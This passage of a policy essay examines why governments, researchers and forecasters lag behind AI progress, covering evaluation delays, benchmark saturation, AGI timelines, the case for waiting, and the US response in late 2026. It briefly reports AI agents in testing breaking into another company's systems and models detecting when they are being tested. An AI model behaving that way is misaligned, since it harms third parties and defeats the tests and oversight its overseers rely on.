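| MIT risk study | Late 2025 | June 2026 | At least 6 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | June 2026 | About 1 month |
| Cybernews | 1 to 9 October 2026 | October 2026 | Under 1 month |

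The Cybernews poll was the quickest but also the smallest. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of the poll's respondents thought AGI already existed and 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With only 103 respondents, even a random sample could be wrong by about 10 percentage points either way.

### A trial with laboratory novices

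In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could also be used to make a biological weapon. AI models had already beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. But written tests don't show whether a beginner can ask the right questions and then follow the AI's answers in the lab. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

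Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the whole series of core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI.

The trial ran in mid-2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, which is quick for a study of this kind. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that same month. The trial remains good evidence that models with high test scores in mid-2025 did not give beginners much practical help. Other researchers can also reuse its tasks and scoring method with newer models. A regulator who cited the 2025 results as evidence that those newer models are safe would be misusing them.

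### How old are the models in published studies?

Medicine provides the most detailed figures. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 publications from 2023 to mid-2026. They measured the gap between the release of the newest model each study named and the study's publication. The average gap rose from about 4 months to 18. The median gap was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints.

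Trials lag further behind the latest models than other research does. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the people who run trials choose old models when they could choose newer ones, and reject the explanation that trials simply take longer. They find that 62 per cent of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies of model families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other research.

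This conclusion seems too strong. The main measure appears to date a study by the latest release in the model family it names, so a trial of a family that still receives updates looks current even if it began years earlier. The longer a trial lasts, the more likely the developer is to abandon the model before the results appear. Both problems would hide the effect of a trial's length. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of current families.

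*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives better evidence that researchers choose weaker models. It compares each model with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests, so publication delays can't explain the gap. Across fields including medicine, law and education, the median paper's model trailed the best by 10.5 points on a standard index of AI capability, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is growing by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't date their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be placed on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

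They also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. Suppose a study finds that a cheap model from 2024, without web access, diagnoses patients badly. If its abstract states that language models fail at diagnosis, a health ministry may reasonably take that as a finding about current AI.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) separates claims about what a model can do, which the next release may overturn, from findings about trust, learning or the organisation of work, which last longer. A labour ministry could still learn from a 2024 study of how staff adapted to a chatbot, but it shouldn't rely on a 2024 list of tasks that AI can't do.

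### Why tests wear out

A test can measure progress only while the best models get some of it right and some wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded one-year gains of 49 percentage points on a set of hard science questions and 67 points on a programming test. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often stop being useful within two years.

The curve that METR uses for time horizons gives a rough idea of why. For a test in which every task takes a person time *t*, a model with time horizon *h* succeeds with odds of

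(*h*/*t*)^β

For models to go from 10 to 90 per cent correct on a test, their odds of a correct answer must rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. If β is 1, the horizon must also rise 81-fold, or about 6.3 doublings. This takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 41 months at the slowest estimate of 196 days per doubling. Scores would take longer to rise this far on a test that mixed short and long tasks.

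FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, stayed useful for less time than either figure. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the test in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the test exhausted.

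Epoch had corrected the problems in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the new version, from June 2026, which followed a review that found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a model that scored 5 per cent overall would have solved only about 9 per cent of the problems with correct answers. But few people can write or check such problems, and Epoch needed 11 months to produce the corrected set, which then lasted three months.

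METR has a different difficulty because timing skilled people on longer tasks takes many hours of expert work. Kwa explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that these times vary a great deal, so one person per task isn't enough. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 50 tasks of 40 hours each, it would need 6,000 hours of expert work, or about three years of one person's working time. The hours needed rise in proportion to task length, so they would double every few months if AI kept improving at its recent pace.

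METR reported results from longer tasks six months after warning that its existing tasks were too short. If models' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have more than tripled in that time. METR evidently noticed the problem and believed it was real, so it spent those months fixing it. A test that has become too easy is still of some use, because it shows the minimum that models can do.

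### Have experts been slow to change their minds?

AI Impacts asks separately about high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and about the automation of every occupation. The dates for high-level machine intelligence come from Portfolio and, for the first two surveys, from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, median | Every occupation, median |
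|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2137 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date experts forecast for high-level machine intelligence came 19 years closer in eight years, and every revision made it earlier. This can look like inertia, because if experts knew their next revision would probably make the date earlier still, they should have moved it already.

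Three revisions are too few to show this. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would bring the date forward one time in eight. The largest revision also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave researchers good reason to change their minds. And between 2016 and 2022, the date for automating all occupations moved 27 years later. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. So experts' dates seem to have moved later and then returned to about where they started, although the 2012–2013 poll asked different people a different question.

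Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have also moved their dates for AGI later. Sarma and colleagues describe the site's 2025 forecasts as putting AGI about five years away. In July 2026 its question list gave October 2032 for the first general AI system, roughly two years later than the 2025 forecasts, although AI was improving fast. People who revise in both directions are probably responding to evidence, though perhaps too little.

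Economists have a better test for forecasts whose outcomes are known. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko used it in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), a study of forecasts of inflation and other economic figures:

outcome − forecast = α + β × (forecast − previous forecast)

A positive β means that forecasters tend to revise in the right direction but not far enough. This β is unrelated to METR's curve. Nobody can apply this test to AGI yet, but researchers can compare forecasts of smaller milestones with what happened.

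Those comparisons suggest that experts have expected AI to progress too slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. Their median forecast was a score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute had found the same tendency in September 2025, when it checked forecasts made in 2022. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, 2.3 per cent.

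These forecasting errors are better evidence that experts change their beliefs slowly than the survey dates are, because the forecasts can be checked against results. But they all concern tests with clear right answers, where AI has improved fastest. The same experts might underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and also expect it to replace office workers sooner than it will.

Forecasters can overreact too. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes its revisions with reasons, reported that AI coding had improved faster than it expected over the previous few months. One of its forecasters cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That is a large change to base on one model, though readers can at least see why he made it.

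### Computing power, grants and reputation

Universities can no longer afford to build the most capable models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson showed in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Academics therefore depend on companies for access to the technology they study, and usually can't examine how a model was trained.

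This doesn't explain why they test weak models, since anyone can pay to use a strong one. Cost may be part of the reason. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't test this, but cost did affect their own audit. They had planned to use one AI model to read the papers, then switched to another partly because it cost about 7 per cent as much. They recommend that funders pay for access to current models.

Grants add another delay. The US National Science Foundation aims to answer most applicants within six months, and a project may then run for several years. Funders can move faster. In 2020, a private scheme called Fast Grants promised decisions on COVID-19 research within 48 hours. Slow grants have plausibly held back research on advanced AI, but showing this would require comparing projects that waited for money with similar ones that didn't.

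The evidence that academics used to avoid discussing AGI is mostly anecdotal. When Müller and Bostrom ran their poll, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. He was a lifelong critic of AI, so his refusal shows little about what AI researchers felt able to discuss. Researchers who did avoid the subject may have had good reason, because earlier generations had damaged the field by promising too much.

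Researchers now talk more openly about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, although neither of the two papers cited here measures how attitudes have changed. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, all but two participants were comfortable discussing the idea, but researchers who agree to such an interview are likely to be comfortable with it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years.

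### Quicker research and what it gives up

Preprints are the easiest way to publish faster. In Iacono's audit of 40 studies, the newest model tested was a median of 395 days old in journal articles and 56 days old in preprints. He chose the studies by hand, so the figures don't describe the whole field. Posting quickly doesn't guarantee recent evidence, as three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested models between 455 and 722 days old.

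Preprints are published without peer review. Iacono produced his in two days with help from GPT-5.6, which suggested studies to include, and no second person screened them. All 40 studies tested an OpenAI model. That might reflect researchers' preferences or what his search happened to find, and he can't tell which. He published his coding of every study so that readers could check it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' argument about trials also appeared as a preprint, and a referee might have questioned it.

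The International AI Safety Report goes through far more checking. Bengio and colleagues had outside specialists review early drafts, then sent a full draft to a panel from more than 30 countries and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Governments have good reason to trust the result, but Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They want continuous testing outside the AI companies, with some test questions kept secret so that developers can't train models on them.

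Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models before their release, which few academics can do. But it depends on the consent of the companies and the American government to do so. An institute that needs access to a company's future models may also hesitate to criticise its current ones in public.

The companies can report fastest. OpenAI's November 2026 update included figures from October that only its staff could have collected, but OpenAI decided what to measure and publish. METR's study of Anthropic's redacted internal data was a compromise between access and independence.

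Universities could also keep slow studies relevant for longer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the AI model with a newer one. But if the model changed halfway through, researchers would have fewer participants for each version and would find it harder to tell which one had helped.

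## When is waiting reasonable rather than inert?

An organisation that hasn't prepared for AGI may have good reasons. Forecasts of its arrival run from next year to the second half of the century, and none of the forecasters has a record of getting such dates right. Rules written now might fit the technology badly and be hard to repeal. A government that waits will know more, and in the meantime it can enforce existing laws on fraud, negligence and unsafe products. If all this is true, many of the slow responses to AI so far were sensible. The argument is weakest where it assumes that a government can act quickly once it knows more.

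### How far apart the forecasts are

Current forecasts give dates for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi estimates when AI will be able to do all AI research without people.

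| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
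| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, including some robotic skills | None stated | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear | Median mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
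| Zvi, November 2026 | AI that can do all AI research | None stated | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The panel's 2050 date assumes that most panellists will come to agree that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Including the other 20 per cent moves the even-odds date to roughly 2057. But the same answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and a ministry deciding whether to prepare should care more about that figure. AI could also bring major change in the 2030s even if AGI arrives later. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture.

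Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that nobody slows AI development down, which makes its dates earlier. A government considering a law to slow development therefore can't read those forecasts as predictions of what will happen.

The AI Futures Project also explains how it arrives at a date. Its preferred method starts from coding uplift, *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In a simple version, *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, so the time until uplift reaches the automated coder's level, *u*\*, is

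*D* × log<sub>2</sub>((*u*\* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for the present uplift *u*, 20 for *u*\* and 5 months for *D*, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. If *u* were only 1.04, close to the lowest value he thinks plausible, the date would be spring 2030. The result therefore depends less on how useful AI is today than on whether its usefulness keeps doubling. The evidence for continued doubling is thin. One important source is a pair of surveys of Anthropic's own staff, and the earlier one covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool. Two other methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

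By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. A year later, after METR's report on Anthropic, he wrote that the "intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An agency that planned around his date would have had to revise its plans twice.

Nobody can check these forecasters against a record, because AGI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none was reliable enough to settle whether AGI will arrive soon. This is a good reason for a ministry not to plan on any one arrival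 date, whether 2027 or 2050.

There is also some evidence that the later dates are too late. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how long a task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts also gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, but if that length kept doubling every four months, AI would go from METR's figure to eight hours in less than six months.

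### What the sceptics argue

Many researchers doubt that today's methods lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a machine needs an internal model of the world, which it can use to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He doesn't think larger language models will supply one. Other sceptics point out that a person can often grasp a new idea from one or two examples, while a language model needs enormous amounts of text. If the sceptics are right, AI will keep failing at unfamiliar work. However, a system that is much faster and cheaper than a person can try many more approaches, so it might automate a lot of work despite learning inefficiently.

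The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers for a 2025 report, and 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Salvaggio, 2025). Salvaggio's title, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, goes further than this finding, because respondents were asked about a method, not a date. A researcher who expected a breakthrough in 2027 could have given the same answer as one who expected AGI in 2100. Developers can also change their methods. The survey is good evidence that researchers doubted the companies' approach in early 2025, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

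Sceptics can also point to confident predictions that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A health service that had taken his advice would now be short of radiologists. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true within Anthropic and some of its customers, but it wasn't true of programming in general. Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress, as they did with the mathematics gold medal that AI won in 2025.

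The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that such predictions have distorted policy. His better argument is that the reasoning behind Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, was thin. He had said so from the start, and he complains that the podcasts that shaped opinion in Washington wouldn't let him reply. In 2025, after Kokotajlo pushed his predicted date later, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* concluded that the United States had built its AI policy on a fantasy. This argument is weaker because it depends on Kokotajlo's latest date. By its logic, his return to 2027 a year later would have made the policy sound again.

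The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario and estimates that AI is progressing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as predicted. Its largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns. Public concern hadn't grown at all on the survey it used, although the forecasters suspect that the survey was a poor measure.

Naam's comparison of benchmark results with companies' records of real work is the most useful sceptical argument for an institution, because analysts can repeat the comparison every few months. If the gap closes, a ministry that waited because of it will know that it no longer has that reason to wait.

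### Do policymakers take AGI too seriously?

Salvaggio thinks policymakers are quick to act on AGI rather than inert. AI companies need investors to believe in AGI, so they present each new model as a step towards it. Politicians with several problems and no solutions are easy to persuade. He adds that officials don't agree on what AGI is. In one interview, Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, and the journalist Ezra Klein went through half a dozen descriptions of it, from a system that does almost any cognitive task to one that can replace people in demanding jobs.

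He also describes how belief in AGI can cause delay. Some experts want to use more energy now, hoping that AGI will work out how to solve the climate crisis. A government that thinks this way puts off a decision it could make today because it expects AGI to make it later.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that most public bodies have no plan for AGI. A government can pursue AGI without preparing for the harm it might do. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a private project to build data centres, with OpenAI's chief executive at his side, but Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. Salvaggio is right that officials should distrust a forecast from a company that profits when people believe it. The forecast could still be true, though, so officials need independent tests, which take time to set up.

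### What acting early costs

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, describes a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators who act early have to guess how a new technology will develop, but waiting makes rules more expensive because companies and their customers come to depend on the technology. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI law, for example, was written early and did not define general-purpose models. When the Environmental Protection Agency restricted lead in petrol in 1973, most cars on American roads already ran on leaded fuel.

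The Collingridge dilemma, which people often cite as a reason to wait, gives just as much reason to act. Collingridge advised expecting mistakes and choosing policies that are quick and cheap to correct.

Many laws are hard to correct. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it and then demand a law, as they have since the printing press. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, and the best-organised companies help to write the rules. Later, the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that officials leave it in place after the reasons for it have gone, which lawyers call ossification.

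Dickinson's example of a rule that protects large companies is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check users' ages. The small platform Bluesky left the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it didn't have the means to comply. Dickinson would rather rely on general laws and let judges apply them to new cases, since fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud.

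General law is suited to harms that resemble old ones. But courts normally award damages only after someone has been harmed, and the defendant may not have enough money to pay them. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, the damages could exceed its developer's total assets.

The drawbacks of acting early are also hard to see, because nobody can count the products that companies never developed. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They recommend that governments start with measures that would be useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as hiring technical staff and developing the ability to test AI systems, rather than wait.

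### Waiting as an option

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes the economic case for waiting in *The Value of Waiting* (2025). Rinehart borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that owns a plot of land can build on it now or later. If it doesn't know what kind of building people will want, the right to decide later is worth money, and the company gives up that right when it builds.

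In the same way, a regulator who writes a rule now gives up some freedom to write a better one later. The rule is worth having now only if its benefits exceed the value of that lost freedom. Rinehart adds that existing law still applies to AI while regulators wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, in addition to the government's powers to protect consumers and recall products. He accepts that waiting makes it harder for companies to plan, because they don't know what the rules will be. For existential risks, he writes that "detection is more important than prevention".

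An option is worth little to someone who can't use it in time. A landowner can hire a builder within weeks, but a legislature may need years to pass a law, even after it has detected a problem. Dickinson's point about ossification strengthens this objection to Rinehart, since procedures that stop officials from correcting an old rule will also slow them when they want a new one.

Waiting may also destroy options. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used similar reasoning to argue for delaying development that nobody could undo. Whether waiting keeps more options open depends on which is harder to reverse, the rule or the technology. A legislature can repeal a law, though it may take a long time, but a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't get the copies back.

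### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on speed. Suppose a harm has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in year 5. Full preparation costs 1 and prevents the harm, which costs 20 if the agency is unprepared. In year 3 the agency will learn for certain whether the harm is coming.

- **Prepare now.** The agency pays 1 whatever happens.
- **Wait, with a response lag of one year.** The agency prepares only if it learns in year 3 that the harm is coming, and it is ready in year 4. The expected cost is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
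- **Wait, with a response lag of four years.** The agency couldn't be ready until year 7. The expected cost is 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- **Spend 0.1 now to cut the lag from four years to one, then wait.** The expected cost is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

Waiting is the best choice for a fast agency and the worst for a slow one, even though both face the same danger and have the same information. The warning comes in year 3 and the harm in year 5, so only an agency that can respond within two years can wait for the warning and still act in time.

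The next table changes one assumption at a time. An agency that prepares now still takes four years to finish.

| What changes | Prepare now | Wait with a four-year lag | Pay 0.1 for a one-year lag, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 0.3 |
| The chance of harm is 2%, not 20% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Early preparation has even odds of being the wrong kind | 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| The agency gets no warning of one real danger in four | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
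| The harm is as likely to come in year 3 as in year 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 |

The second and third rows of figures show the sceptics' best cases. If the danger is unlikely, even a slow agency does better to wait than to prepare in full. If nobody yet knows what to prepare for, much early spending may be wasted. But in both cases the agency does better still by spending money to become faster, which at these costs is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds about half of one per cent.

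Waiting fails when the warning is unreliable or comes too late. For a fast agency, waiting costs less than preparing now unless it misses almost one real danger in five. If the harm costs 2,000 instead of 20, that threshold falls to about one in 570. Warnings about AGI may be unreliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. In the last row, half of the danger arrives in the year of the warning, and speed alone can't help. The cheapest course is then to pay for the shorter lag and also prepare immediately, at a total cost of 1.1.

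The model leaves out much, including harm that preparation can reduce but not prevent, and disagreement among officials about what a warning means. A government also can't look up the model's probabilities, but it can measure how long it takes to respond. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in months, while the EU's AI Act took years. An argument for waiting that holds for the institute may therefore be wrong for a legislature.

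Waiting can also be reasonable for one part of a policy but not another. A labour ministry might reasonably wait until jobs start to disappear before it pays more to people who lose them, particularly if companies take decades to reorganise around AI. But Sarma and colleagues point out that creating retraining places and portable benefits takes years of legislation and administration, so the ministry can postpone the payments but not the work of building a system to make them. For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

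Zvi, who gives superintelligence a substantial chance of arriving in 2027, similarly calls a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events can't happen that year, or if it has no fallback in case they take longer.

### Telling deliberate delay from inertia

An outsider can look for three signs that an organisation is waiting on purpose. It has given its reasons, it has set a date for looking at the question again, and it has named something that would change its mind. An organisation that has never thought about AGI will have done none of these. Some earlier delays pass the test better than others:

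| Delay | Stated reason | Date | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| American committee on leaded petrol, 1926 | It found no clear case of poisoning from the fuel | None | Nothing named, though it urged more research |
| DuPont on CFCs, 1974 | The science was unsettled | Two or three years | Credible research showing a significant threat |
| Newsom's veto of SB 1047, 2024 | The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models | None | Nothing named, though he commissioned a report |
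| EU rules for high-risk AI, 2026 | Technical standards were late | December 2027 and August 2028 | The Commission proposed a condition, and legislators chose fixed dates |
| British law on frontier AI, since 2024 | Other priorities, and existing law was adequate | None | Ministers will legislate "wherever necessary" |

The signs are useful but easy to fake. DuPont showed all three and still took 12 years to support an international limit. It had promised to act on credible research without saying who would decide what was credible, and nothing happened automatically when its two or three years were up. Newsom set no date but signed a different AI safety law a year later. An organisation can also have good reasons for waiting that it doesn't disclose, perhaps to avoid revealing a weakness in its defences.

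One way to tell reasonable waiting from inertia is to ask what will happen if everyone forgets about the decision. The EU's postponed duties will begin anyway unless legislators act again. In Britain nothing will happen, because the government has set no date and "wherever necessary" could describe any situation or none. Rinehart's argument for waiting is open to the same objection, because he would hold back until regulators understand what needs regulating but doesn't say how anyone would know when they do. Dickinson isn't really proposing to wait, since he thinks new technology should rarely need a new law.

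The worked example suggests that spending also helps show whether a delay is deliberate. An organisation that is waiting for evidence should be paying to collect it and to shorten the time it takes to respond. Britain is doing the first but not the second. Its AI Security Institute could notice a dangerous ability early, but if existing law didn't cover it, ministers would still have to write a new law and get it passed.

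## Does a crisis make institutions act?

A government that waits for a warning assumes the warning will make it act. The United States got one on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ten weeks later, five large AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

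### How an event becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy, and explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why some moments produce laws when most don't. He thought that three things develop largely independently of one another:

- **Problems:** the conditions that officials think they should do something about.
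- **Policies:** the proposals that specialists work out, often years before any politician wants one.
- **Politics:** elections, the public mood and who holds office.

A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to attach a workable proposal to a problem while politicians are interested. It closes when politicians think they have dealt with the problem, when they try to and fail, or when the event that opened it drops out of the news. Advocates who start writing their proposal after the event may therefore finish too late.

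In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland found that a disaster does more to change policy when an organised group is ready to explain what it means. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers came to Congress with plans for reducing the damage next time. No comparable group came after hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief. Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 512 days later. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, however, supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both already organised, and they fought over whether the accident showed that reactors were dangerous or that their safety systems worked.

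Attention can also fade after Congress acts, as happened in aviation security, a subject of Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006). In 1996 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to certify the companies that screened airline passengers, but the agency still had no final rule in force on 11 September 2001. Within 69 days of the attacks, Congress passed a law that gave passenger screening to a new federal agency.

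These theories are easy to misuse because anyone can say after a law has passed that a policy window must have been open. The events of 2026 are a fairer test because nobody yet knows whether they will lead to a law.

### The argument against wake-up calls

Many people with a favourite AI policy expect an accident or an attack to make it politically possible. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht thinks they rely on this too much. He compares them to the French defence establishment of the 1930s, which took Germany's behaviour as a wake-up call and by 1938 had finished the Maginot Line, the fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

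His argument has four parts:

1. **There may be no shock.** Safeguards may prevent small harms until a determined group causes a large one, and jobs may disappear too gradually to make headlines. Near-misses rarely change policy.
2. **People may not connect the shock with AI.** After a cyberattack, they will first see the failed power grid. Investigators may establish AI's part in it only after politicians have tightened the rules on cybersecurity and moved on.
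3. **The shock may draw attention to a side issue.** A damaging deepfake, for example, would bring in different experts and lead to different laws.
4. **The first shock counts most.** Once politicians have taken positions and passed laws, a second event changes less.

On this view, a shock helps only people who have prepared for that kind of shock. Leicht recommends getting better at tracing harm to AI, and allying with groups such as unions before a crisis makes those groups powerful.

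### July to December 2026

| Date | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | 0 |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower AI development | 53 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 70 |
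| 4 October | President Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | 75 |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | 105 |
| 2 December | Sponsors publish a draft of the SAFE AI Act | 134 |
| 3 December | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act, and the White House sets dates for the accord | 135 |

The companies could act fastest because they needed nobody's consent to stop their own work, though this also left them free to resume when they chose. After OpenAI's July shutdown and two-week training pause, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

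By September people inside the industry were raising the alarm. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Amodei then published his essay, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the founder of xAI agreed with him, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter that cited the summer's incidents and asked the Senate for binding standards. Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress couldn't rush.

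Fifteen days after his "hoax" remark, Trump signed the accord with the companies. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to an Associated Press article carried by WPXI. The following Sunday he announced the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

On 3 December the task force met the companies and gave the accord some dates, which CNA (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to:

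- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models;
- announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways.

The companies are to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee at each company meet to review compliance.

These dates are better than a general promise because outsiders can check in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and the accord remains voluntary. It could also help close the policy window if politicians come to believe they have dealt with the problem.

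### Who had a proposal ready?

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had probably written most of the FRONTIER Act before they knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the breach. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then split it into smaller bills, and the part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) carries a time stamp from the morning after OpenAI's disclosure.

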